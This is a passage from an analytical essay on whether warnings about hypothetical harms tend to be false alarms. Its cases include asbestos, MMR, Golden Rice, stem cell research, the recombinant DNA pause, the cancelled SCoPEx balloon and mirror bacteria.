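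The definition also tests only the critics' complaint about regulation of risks that do not exist, and not their complaint about heavy regulation of minor risks. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which supplied many of the 88 cases, includes scares that exaggerated a very small risk. Hansen and his co-authors would class such a risk as real however much the regulation cost. Under their definition, the proposed limit on arsenic in drinking water could not count as a false alarm even if it cost $40 million for each life saved.

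Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a different method and found a much higher rate of false alarms. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, using a list that another researcher had published in 1977, and judged them with decades of hindsight. He counted alarms whether or not a government had acted on them, and reached a verdict on each. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the resulting book in *Resources*, reports that he found 18 warnings valid and 13 (42 per cent) mistaken. The two studies differ on the cranberry scare of 1959, when Americans feared that a weedkiller on the fruit caused cancer. The review calls it a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner call it undecided.

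Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true.

### Harm without regulation

In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner class the case as an alarm without regulation.

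Parents acted on the alarm anyway, and in England the share of two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to 80 per cent in 2003–04. Hansen and Tickner mention the fall but report that vaccination was recovering, and that a mumps outbreak at the time mostly affected young adults who had missed the vaccine for other reasons. In 2012 and 2013 a measles outbreak around Swansea, in Wales, led to about 1,200 reported cases and one death. Many of the patients were children whose parents had not vaccinated them during the scare. A count of mistaken restrictions would leave out such harm.

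Nuclear power is harder to classify. Critics say that fear after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident stopped the United States from building reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that no law imposed the halt and that its causes were mostly economic. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident, electricity companies had already postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. That is a good reason not to blame the accident for the whole decline, but it doesn't show how many reactors companies would have built later if the public had been less afraid.

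Losses are even harder to measure when a product was never developed. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to its 2001 volume acknowledges that too much precaution can deprive a society of innovations and whole lines of research. Researchers can sometimes estimate the loss when a particular product has been waiting for approval, as with Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop. But if a company drops an idea because it expects a ban, there may be no product to assess, and patients may not know what they missed. Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms can also encourage innovation, citing the sweeteners that companies invented after the alarm about saccharin, whose low price had discouraged them from developing alternatives. Nobody can make a similar list of the inventions that other restrictions prevented.

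### A century of warnings about asbestos

The European Environment Agency's own studies begin with the opposite mistake, which is responding too late to real hazards. According to its *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each contributor when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it, what their action or inaction cost, and what others could learn. The first volume's cases include benzene, BSE and antibiotics in animal feed. PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs* reports that the second volume added 20 more. In many of the early cases, decades passed between the warning and effective action.

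Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire, is one of the longest cases. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, begins with the opening of a mine in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles were jagged like glass. The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked in an asbestos factory for 14 years. The man said the nine others working in the same room when he started had all died. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906 but added that factories now took more care over dust. Nobody checked what had happened to the nine, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among asbestos textile workers.

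By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A British government study of 363 workers in 1930 found the lung disease asbestosis in a quarter of them, and in two thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Parliament responded in 1931 with dust regulations that covered only parts of the manufacturing process. Inspectors had brought just two prosecutions under them by 1968.

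Evidence that asbestos causes cancer accumulated from the 1930s. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at an asbestos factory in Rochdale had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. He published the result although the company's directors tried to suppress it. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos, some of them as children playing on waste dumps. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough, and the cancer took about 40 years to appear.

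France banned asbestos in 1997, and Britain and the European Union followed in 1999. According to a Dutch estimate, the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion guilders if it had banned asbestos in 1965 rather than 1993. Asbestos was useful for insulating boilers and slowing fires, but substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, and for some uses much earlier.

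Gee and Greenberg explain why it was so easy to reassure people. The diseases take decades to develop, so any study of sick workers measures the effects of old conditions. By then factories have usually reduced the dust, so a company can say its present workers are safe, and nobody can prove otherwise for another 20 to 40 years.

But asbestosis was a present harm when Deane recorded it. British authorities neglected an injury they had evidence of, and critics of AI speculation accuse regulators of doing the same today. CFCs offer stronger support for paying attention to hypothetical harms, because chemists predicted the damage before anyone had measured it.

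### What a fair count would need

The agency's case studies cannot show how often early warnings were false, because the editors looked for warnings that harm had confirmed. A book about 30 ignored warnings that came true would have the same contents whether governments had ignored 40 warnings in all or 4,000.

Hansen's list has the opposite bias, since it contains only precautions that somebody had already called mistaken. It is good evidence that critics' favourite examples of false alarms are often wrong, but we can't use it to estimate how many precautions are unnecessary overall. Hansen and Tickner go further and conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, although they are comparing two collections compiled in different ways.

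They also explain the small number of false alarms in a way that weakens their case for more precaution. Regulators are slow and companies can challenge them in court, so officials tend to act only when the evidence is fairly strong. Governments that acted on weaker evidence would probably prevent more harm, but they would also raise more false alarms.

A fair count would have to include all four combinations of risk and response.

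| | The government restricted the activity | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | Timely precaution | Missed warning |
| The risk was not real | False alarm | A scare without regulation, which may still do damage |

*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) compared how strictly the two regulated risks, using a method that would also help estimate how often early alarms were false. The researchers distrusted studies based on a few famous cases, so they combined hundreds of published lists into 2,878 distinct risks, drew 100 at random, and scored European and American regulation of each for every year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference in strictness. The work took about two years, even though they did not assess which of the risks were real.

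To count false alarms, researchers could select warnings by the date they were issued, before looking at what happened next. They could start with the annual reports of Britain's factory inspectors. In 1898 Deane listed asbestos as one of four dusty trades under observation, and a historian could follow up the other three and every other warning in the reports. The people judging whether each risk was real should not know whether the government had acted. They would also have to recognise precautions that worked, because a successful ban prevents the harm that would have confirmed the warning. Countries that did not impose the ban could provide that evidence.

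The researchers would also have to record the size of each loss, since one missed warning can cause a larger loss than many false alarms combined. They would need to include risks that were real but small and expensive to regulate.

### Technologies that do not exist yet

Nearly all of the 88 cases concern chemicals, food, medicines or radiation. Mazur's list is similar, judging by the examples in Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*, which include thalidomide, DDT and X-rays. A toxicologist who suspects a sweetener can feed it to rats, compare it with thousands of other substances and track the health of people who use it. Nobody can do this with a mirror-image bacterium or an AI system that has not been built, so there is no reason to expect warnings about them to be wrong as often as warnings about food additives.

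Some of the experience may still be useful. The European Environment Agency points out that people knew early on that CFCs and certain other synthetic chemicals would spread everywhere and last for many years, which was a reason for care even before anyone could say what damage they would do. A microbe that reproduces in the wild would also be hard to recall, and so might software that copies itself. Companies and officials will probably behave in similar ways too, because the directors who tried to suppress Doll's findings were protecting a business, and the makers of other products have the same motive.

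The definition of a false alarm is much harder to transfer, because high confidence that an activity was harmless usually comes from continued use or testing of the product. If governments banned a machine before anyone had built it, there would be no such evidence, so the ban could never qualify as a false alarm, however unnecessary it was, and nobody could measure the benefits it had prevented.

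## How worry about hypothetical harm can slow a technology

Some feared technologies do get built, so researchers can measure whether they were delayed. Showing that a product came late is still easier than showing that worry delayed it. Worry can slow a technology in several ways, some of which leave no record.

### From worry to delay

Worry about hypothetical harm most commonly slows a technology through approval rules. Officials who suspect a type of product might be harmful can require every developer to test for that harm before selling anything. *The Future of Food and Law II* (ISAAA, 2026) describes a workshop for Philippine judges run by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes genetically modified (GM) crops. One speaker said government reviews of GM crops take 35 to 40 working days, and another said the safety assessment takes 10 to 14 years. If both are right, nearly all the time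 passes before the official review begins. Not all of it is delay, because breeders would need some of those years anyway.

Courts can stop work quickly. In December 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court halted the field testing, planting and import of GM crops. It reversed the decision eight months later, but by then the government had changed its rules for approving such crops. ISAAA's *USDA GAIN Releases Philippine Biotechnology Update* (2016) reports a US government warning that the switch to the new rules was delaying applications and might interrupt supplies of animal feed.

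Funders can end a project without banning it by giving its money to a less controversial one. The public can refuse a product that regulators allow, as many American shoppers did with irradiated food, or object before the product exists. Ng (2026), in *Malaysian farmers, environmental groups call for rejection of GMO rice trial*, reports that 61 organisations asked Malaysia's biosafety board to turn down a field trial of herbicide-tolerant rice. They had objected to a similar trial proposed in 2019, which the applicant later abandoned. Opposition may have been the reason, but companies also drop trials because the money runs out or the plants perform poorly.

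Researchers sometimes hold back voluntarily. A group of scientists may announce a halt, but a doctoral student who quietly picks a safer subject leaves no record. Any list of delays is therefore likely to overrepresent court orders, which come with a date and written reasons.

### What the delay argument has to show

To prove the delay argument for a particular technology, somebody has to show four things:

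1. The technology was ready, or would have been if nobody had worried.
2. The worry held it up, and not something else.
3. People would have benefited from having it sooner.
4. The feared harm was absent, or smaller than the benefit.

The first two are hard to separate. A crop that grows badly is not ready, but it may grow badly because regulation made it too expensive to breed a better one. The fourth covers more than false alarms, since a delay can cause more deaths than it prevents even when the risk is real.

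### Golden Rice

Critics of precaution cite Golden Rice more than almost any other example. Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. In the 1990s the plant scientist Ingo Potrykus and his colleagues added genes that make the grain produce it too, which turns the grain yellow. They hoped to help children with vitamin A deficiency, which can cause blindness and makes infections such as measles more dangerous. *Time* magazine put Potrykus on its cover in 2000 and said the rice could save a million children a year.

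Greenpeace and other groups opposed Golden Rice because they feared that it might contaminate other varieties or have unknown effects on health. They also suspected that companies were using it to win acceptance for GM crops in general. In 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter asking Greenpeace to stop its campaign. As of 2026, no country grows Golden Rice commercially.

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) is the best-known attempt to estimate the harm caused by the delay. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that the rice could have gone on sale in India in 2002. Using the pessimistic version of an earlier forecast, they estimated that it would have saved about 204,000 years of healthy life annually, or roughly 9 per cent of what the country was losing to vitamin A deficiency. Over ten years that comes to about 2 million years, but they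 reported 1.4 million because economists give future benefits less weight than immediate ones.

Their other main figure, $199 million a year, comes from a model of the government's decision. Let *N* be the value of the rice after the ordinary costs of introducing it, about $2.76 billion. Let *G* be the "perceived costs", meaning whatever extra costs the government believes the rice might bring, including political ones. The government can introduce the rice at once, which it values at

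*N* − *G*

or wait until it learns whether the perceived costs are real. Waiting is worth

*q* × *N* × *h* / (*μ* + *h*)

where *q* is the chance that the perceived costs turn out to be zero, *h* is the yearly chance of finding out, and *μ* is the rate at which the government discounts the future. Wesseler and Zilberman set *q* at 50 per cent, *h* at 10 per cent and *μ* at about 3 per cent, so waiting is worth $1.07 billion. A government that behaves as the model assumes will wait only if *G* is above $1.7 billion, the difference between $2.76 billion and $1.07 billion. Spread over ten years with interest, that is $199 million a year.

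The model also suggests why opponents might raise new objections just before a decision. Each dollar of perceived cost counts against immediate approval as much as $1.63 of ordinary cost if the government expects the doubts to be settled in ten years, and as much as $1.89 if it expects them to be settled in two. Waiting costs less when the doubts will be settled sooner, so a smaller doubt is enough to justify it.

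Wesseler and Zilberman reasoned that because India had not approved a beneficial crop, its government "must perceive additional costs", and then calculated how large those costs would have to be. Nobody measured the perceived costs, and the formula does not include protests, lobbying or officials' stated reasons. The model would have given the same $199 million if a clerical error had caused the delay. It can therefore estimate how strong opposition would have to be to explain the delay without showing that opposition does explain it.

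The threshold also depends on what the government is assumed to have believed. It falls from $1.7 billion to about $0.7 billion if the government was certain about the costs and the date of approval.

The estimate of life years measures what India lost by not having the rice, whatever the reason. It depends on the 2002 start but not on the perceived costs. The Scientific American opinion piece *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* went further, describing the losses as "real deaths" for which opponents should answer.

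### Was the rice ready?

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover blame plant breeding for most of the delay. The 2000 prototype contained far too little beta-carotene and was a variety that farmers in the affected countries would not have grown. Scientists at the company Syngenta produced a much better set of genes by 2005. Breeders then had to get those genes into local varieties without harming the plants, which takes some luck because the genes land at random places in the plant's DNA. Each successful insertion is called an "event".

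Stone and Glover (2016) report in *Disembedding grain* that the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines was testing nine Golden Rice events by 2008. It chose one for larger trials from 2011 to 2013, but the plants yielded less than otherwise identical rice. Stone and Glover later explained in *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe*, published in The Conversation, that the added genes had disrupted other genes. Breeders switched to a different event, and by 2017 field trials showed that it grew adequately. If this account is right, farmers would not have had a useful crop in 2002 even under perfect political conditions.

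Activists destroyed a Golden Rice test plot in 2013, but this probably made little difference, according to *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, a WashU news release about Stone's research. Stone also said that nobody had yet submitted the rice to the Philippine plant regulator for approval when the country's Supreme Court suspended GM trials in 2015.

In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied to critics that they had taken the 2002 date from the expectations of experienced breeders and genetic engineers. They argued that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Regulators approve each event separately, and each approval is expensive, so developers tend to choose one event and cross it into one local variety after another. Without that expense, breeders could have put the genes directly into many varieties at once and kept the plants that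 did best.

This is their best answer, because it could mean that the rules caused the breeding failure. It does not justify the 2002 date, since the better genes did not exist until 2005. IRRI also had nine events to choose from in 2008 and still picked one that lowered yields. More extensive testing might have revealed the problem sooner, perhaps by several years, but nobody has shown how much time it would have saved.

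A conventionally bred rice gives some idea of what might have happened to Golden Rice without GM rules. In the 1990s IRRI bred a variety called IR-68144 to contain more iron. It yielded poorly and was vulnerable to pests, and its iron content varied with the place and season. So breeders can have these problems even when nobody fears the plant. But the Philippines still released IR-68144, in a category for low-yielding rice with special qualities. With lighter rules, Golden Rice might have reached some farmers earlier in an equally imperfect form.

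### Where the figure of 106,000 deaths comes from

Abi Olvera, founder of DC Abundance and research director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, estimates in *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (2026) that the delay to golden rice killed about 106,000 children in 11 countries between 2006 and 2024, with a range of 71,000 to 141,000, and blinded at least 210,000. Olvera calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, publishes the full calculation and invites corrections. Reason reported the estimate in June 2026 in *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice*.

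For each country and year, Olvera starts with the number of children who died before the age of five and estimates how many died because of vitamin A deficiency. Olvera then excludes children already protected by vitamin A supplements and estimates how many of the rest Golden Rice would have saved, assuming that farmers would have adopted it gradually. The rice would have supplied only part of the vitamin A a child needs, for example 19 per cent in India. The published range reflects disagreement about how much vitamin A reduces child deaths. Trials of supplements, taken together, suggest a reduction of 12 to 24 per cent, but the largest trial found almost none.

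Olvera blames a campaign led by Greenpeace, and Reason repeats the accusation. The calculation does not separate Greenpeace's influence from poor yields, slow regulators or other causes. It compares the real world with one in which Golden Rice was ready in 2005 and countries began planting it between 2006 and 2013. If every country instead starts in 2018, the year after the successful field trials, the total for the same period falls by more than 90%. Two other changes to the calculation also each have a large effect on their own.

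| Assumption | Estimated deaths, 2006–2024 |
|---|---|
| As published | 106,000 |
| The body converts beta-carotene from rice no better than from other plants | About 53,000 |
| 13 per cent of the beta-carotene survives storage, not 65 per cent | About 40,000 |
| Every country starts planting in 2018 | About 9,000 |

The storage figure is questionable because a study Olvera cites found about 60 per cent of the beta-carotene left after three weeks, but only 13 per cent after ten. Families and merchants often keep rice longer than that. The later start date may also be wrong, since regulation may have slowed the breeding. Even so, most of the 106,000 deaths can be counted only if the rice was ready by 2005.

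India accounts for 79,000 of the deaths, and the model may overstate the deficiency there. It implies that about 40 per cent of Indian children were deficient in vitamin A in 2017, but a national survey using newer methods found 17.5 per cent between 2016 and 2018. The Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 17,000 deaths worldwide to vitamin A deficiency in 2021. In Olvera's model, Golden Rice would have prevented 10,300 deaths that year in only 11 countries. Estimates of such deaths vary with the method, but it would be surprising if a crop that met a fifth of a child's vitamin A needs could prevent more than half of the deaths.

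It is also uncertain how much Golden Rice would help the children who need it most. The body needs fat to absorb vitamin A, and deficient children often eat little fat and have gut infections that interfere with absorption. A 2012 trial found that the rice worked well in children, but they were eating balanced meals. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 for ethical breaches, though nobody had challenged its measurements. Stone and Glover wrote in 2020 that no study had yet shown an improvement in people who were deficient.

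Farmers might not have planted Golden Rice either. *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory* (Glover, Kim and Stone, 2020) examines how likely commercial growers were to adopt the rice, because many families at risk of vitamin A deficiency do not grow rice themselves. According to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, the study drew on surveys and interviews with more than 115 farmers in one of the main rice-growing areas of the Philippines. IRRI had bred the trait into varieties that were becoming less popular there, and poor families were unlikely to pay extra for the rice.

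Other measures were meanwhile reducing vitamin A deficiency. In the Philippines, the share of children with the deficiency fell from 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008, at least partly because of supplements, nutrition education and a law requiring manufacturers to fortify common foods. Wesseler and Zilberman accept this but point out that deficiency remained common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where they expected the alternatives to be expensive. That is a good reason to want Golden Rice in India, but it doesn't show that the rice would have worked as well there as the modellers assumed.

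### The Philippine court ruling

The evidence that worry delayed Golden Rice is much stronger for the period after April 2024. The Philippines had declared the rice safe to eat in 2019 and approved commercial planting in July 2021. Farmers harvested almost 70 tons in 2022. That October, the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace's Philippine branch and others petitioned the Supreme Court, which referred the case to the Court of Appeals in April 2023.

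*CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (Pulta, 2024) reports that a year later the appeal judges revoked the planting permits for Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant. They cited the precautionary principle and a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, good or bad. They also suspended all applications involving GM organisms until the government improved its risk assessments and monitoring.

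The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), which had developed the local version with IRRI, appealed to the Supreme Court. PhilRice says that the Court of Appeals modified its ruling in August 2024, but the ban on commercial planting remained. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (December 2025) reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and that government projects to support the two crops had also stopped. Olvera's 2026 dashboard still lists the case as pending.

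The cause is fairly clear in this case. Golden Rice had a permit, and farmers in the Philippines were growing it until April 2024, when a court ordered them to stop because of harm that nobody had observed. Golden Rice therefore passes the first two tests there for the period after the order, whatever one thinks of the earlier years.

The benefit lost in the Philippines is probably small. By Olvera's own estimate, Golden Rice would prevent about 130 deaths a year there even if farmers grew no other rice, and in 2024 they were far from doing that. Most of the deaths in these estimates occur in India, where nobody has shown that fear, rather than breeding problems, kept the rice from farmers.

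Food safety agencies in Australia and New Zealand, Canada, the United States and the Philippines all found no reason to keep Golden Rice off the market. That is good evidence that the rice is safe to eat, but contamination of other crops can still ruin farmers without making anyone ill. In 2006 traces of an unapproved GM rice turned up in American supplies, and several countries restricted imports. Bayer, the company responsible, agreed in 2011 to pay farmers $750 million. A Philippine farmer who sells organic or traditional rice could therefore lose money even if Golden Rice is perfectly safe. Compensation rules might deal with that risk while doing much less harm than a ban.

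The ruling did not stop GM rice in the Philippines altogether. Regulators approved another GM variety, with extra iron and zinc, for planting in April 2026, according to ISAAA. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG also objected to this variety, citing health, the environment and farmers' livelihoods. The variety's developers still have to register it and test its nutritional value, so it is too early to say whether it will reach the public faster than Golden Rice did.

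### Measuring delay with a comparison group

To measure the effect of worry, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. For Golden Rice they have had to assume the answer, because no country welcomed the crop early and could serve as a comparison. Research on human embryonic stem cells comes closer to a natural experiment. These cells can develop into almost any tissue, and scientists first isolated them in 1998 from embryos left over from fertility treatment. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing batches of cells, called lines. Researchers could still create new lines with private money, and other countries had their own rules.

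Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used these differences to estimate the policy's effect. They compared how often American and foreign scientists published work that built on the field's most important early papers, before and after 2001. They also studied RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that dates from about the same time and that the policy did not affect, to help avoid mistaking a general change in American biology for an effect of the new rules.

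Suppose that American and foreign scientists each published 100 stem cell papers before the policy, and that afterwards the foreign scientists published 200 and the Americans 130. If both groups' output grew equally fast in the comparison field, one would expect 200 American stem cell papers as well. The shortfall is 70 papers, or 35 per cent, even though American output rose. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

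The real shortfall in American research was 35 to 40 per cent of the expected level, and most of it came between 2001 and 2003. The research later recovered, mainly through scientists at leading universities and those who worked with foreign partners. Researchers with neither advantage probably had a harder time.

The gap between American and foreign output overstates the loss to the world's research, because a few American scientists moved abroad, which lowered American output and raised foreign output. Roger Pedersen, for example, left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, in 2001. Still, the estimate is based on observed changes in two groups of scientists, whereas Wesseler and Zilberman had only one country and one outcome.

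The study, though, is about lost funding, not fear of hypothetical harm. Opponents objected mainly to the destruction of embryos, which they considered a present moral wrong that no further evidence of safety could have made acceptable. The result shows that a restriction on funding can slow research for a few years, and a restriction prompted by a hypothetical danger might well do the same. But the study measured only the number of papers. The delay argument also needs evidence that the missing papers would have led to treatments, and that patients went without them.

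## Research halted before the harm is possible

Unlike the limits on stem cell funding, some halts to research responded to harm that nobody had observed. Geneticists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and later resumed most of them under rules. A Harvard team that planned a balloon experiment to study a way of cooling the planet cancelled it in 2024 before any flight. Biologists who once hoped to build mirror-image bacteria now want to prevent anyone from building them.

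### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, asked what would happen if the bacteria got into people, and Berg put the experiment off. Two years later Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a much easier way to move genes into bacteria, so one scientist's decision to wait could no longer prevent such experiments.

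In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were judging a potential risk with little data. Berg later said that everyone observed the pause.

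The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". According to Campos, Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and the participants started on guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the researchers it funded in June 1976.

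Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH then collected the missing evidence by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules that year, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

The rules slowed some work. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard tried to clone the human insulin gene at Porton Down, a British military laboratory with the strict containment the rules required. The attempt failed when rat DNA contaminated the samples. Scientists working with Genentech avoided the strictest rules by assembling the gene chemically, and had bacteria making human insulin the same year. The insulin went on sale in the early 1980s, so the rules seem to have harmed Gilbert's group much more than patients.

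### A needless scare, or a pause that kept public trust

*Mirror Life* (Turner, 2025) summarises an essay by Alexander Titus, who writes on biotechnology policy. Titus lists recombinant DNA among several technologies that brought benefits after people had called for bans to prevent disasters that never happened. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, also came to think the alarm was a mistake. By Hansen and Tickner's definition, the alarm was probably mostly false, since officials restricted the work and later evidence showed that the common experiments were safe. But the original request was narrower than the rules that followed, and part of it remains in force. American researchers who want to make a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors rely on may still need special approval.

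On a favourable reading, the precautions made the research acceptable to the public. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at its universities for several months while a panel of residents examined them. It then allowed them under a local ordinance. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) argue in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* that the ordinance gave companies stability, and that Biogen built its pilot plant in Cambridge because the rules were clear. The city later became the world's leading centre for biotechnology. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were already there, so the industry might have grown without the ordinance, but the strict rules did not drive it away.

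Gillum and colleagues also note that later critics faulted Asilomar for involving so few members of the public. If the pause did earn trust, the residents' panel in Cambridge may deserve as much credit as the scientists in California. Even if the danger was mostly imaginary, the pause could still have been worth the modest delay to research.

### The balloon that never flew

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back into space. The best-known proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concluded in 2025 that such methods could cool the planet relatively quickly but could also have many unintended consequences. These could include damage to the ozone layer, changes in rainfall, and a rapid return of the warming if the spraying stopped.

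Harvard's SCoPEx (Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment) was far too small to do any of this. Frank Keutsch, David Keith and their colleagues planned to send a balloon up about 20 kilometres and release up to 2 kilograms of material, probably calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. The balloon would then fly back through the plume, about a kilometre long, and measure how the particles spread and reacted with the air. The team hoped to learn whether calcium carbonate would harm ozone less than the sulphur compounds that volcanoes emit.

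The team wanted to test the balloon and its instruments over northern Sweden in June 2021 without releasing any particles. That February the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, and three Swedish environmental groups asked the organisers to cancel. They objected that nobody had consulted the Saami, that using the technology could be catastrophic, and that the prospect of it might weaken efforts to cut emissions. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight at the end of March. Harvard's advisory committee recommended holding no flights in Sweden until the team had talked to the public there. No flight took place, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment.

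By the four tests of delay, worry clearly stopped the 2021 flight, but its role in the final decision is less certain. Keith had left for the University of Chicago in 2023, and Keutsch said he wanted to focus on other research. The direct loss was measurements that laboratory work and computer models cannot fully replace. The two sides disagreed about whether anyone should ever use the technology, and whether people would have benefited from the measurements depends on the answer.

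Researchers learned something about consent from the cancellation, without learning anything about particles. The opposition in Sweden had stopped a university team that had an advisory committee and published its plans in advance, but the cancellation did not stop less careful people. In Mexico in 2022, a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide, without the public review that Harvard had arranged. Mexico's government responded by announcing a ban in January 2023.

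### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can already make many mirror-image molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be a living cell made of them. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse every kind of molecule in a cell at once.

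*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* that December alongside a 299-page technical report, explains how such a cell might cause harm. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system kills them. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that are chiral, so they might not recognise a mirror version. Immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which helps start antibody production. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria that evaded all these defences could multiply inside the body until they killed the host. Many animals and plants have similar weaknesses, so the same bacteria might infect a wide range of species.

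Mirror bacteria would also have to survive outdoors. Viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria could not use many ordinary nutrients, but some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli* grows well on those alone. Engineers could also add genes that let a mirror cell consume ordinary glucose. If the bacteria spread like an invasive species, nobody could distribute enough medicine or resistant crops to protect whole ecosystems.

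The evidence is much better for some steps than for others. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but calls the evidence on immunity less certain. One reason is that the immune system identifies invaders partly by sugar chains called glycans, which occur in nature with varying handedness, so a mirror cell might be easier to detect than its proteins alone suggest. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete badly and were unlikely to survive well. Adamala and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out the worst outcome, but they consider the evidence strong enough that nobody should create mirror life without compelling new evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

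### How the field changed its mind

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by ordinary life. Few people pursued this because mirror organisms seemed so far off. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria as one of them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the foundation awarded two grants in 2019, together worth nearly $4 million. Funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

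John Glass, a specialist in synthetic cells who attended, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The doubts came from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was studying catastrophic biological risks with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In 2022 he took them to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, but none could reassure him. By 2024 several people who had planned to build parts of a mirror cell, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, were helping to write the warning.

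The projects to create whole mirror cells have since shrunk or ended. A team writing for Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. The immediate loss is therefore a few research programmes and whatever biologists would have learned from them about how cells work. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), mirror bacteria have few other benefits. They might produce mirror-image drugs cheaply, but better chemical methods could probably meet that need.

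### From a warning to a moratorium

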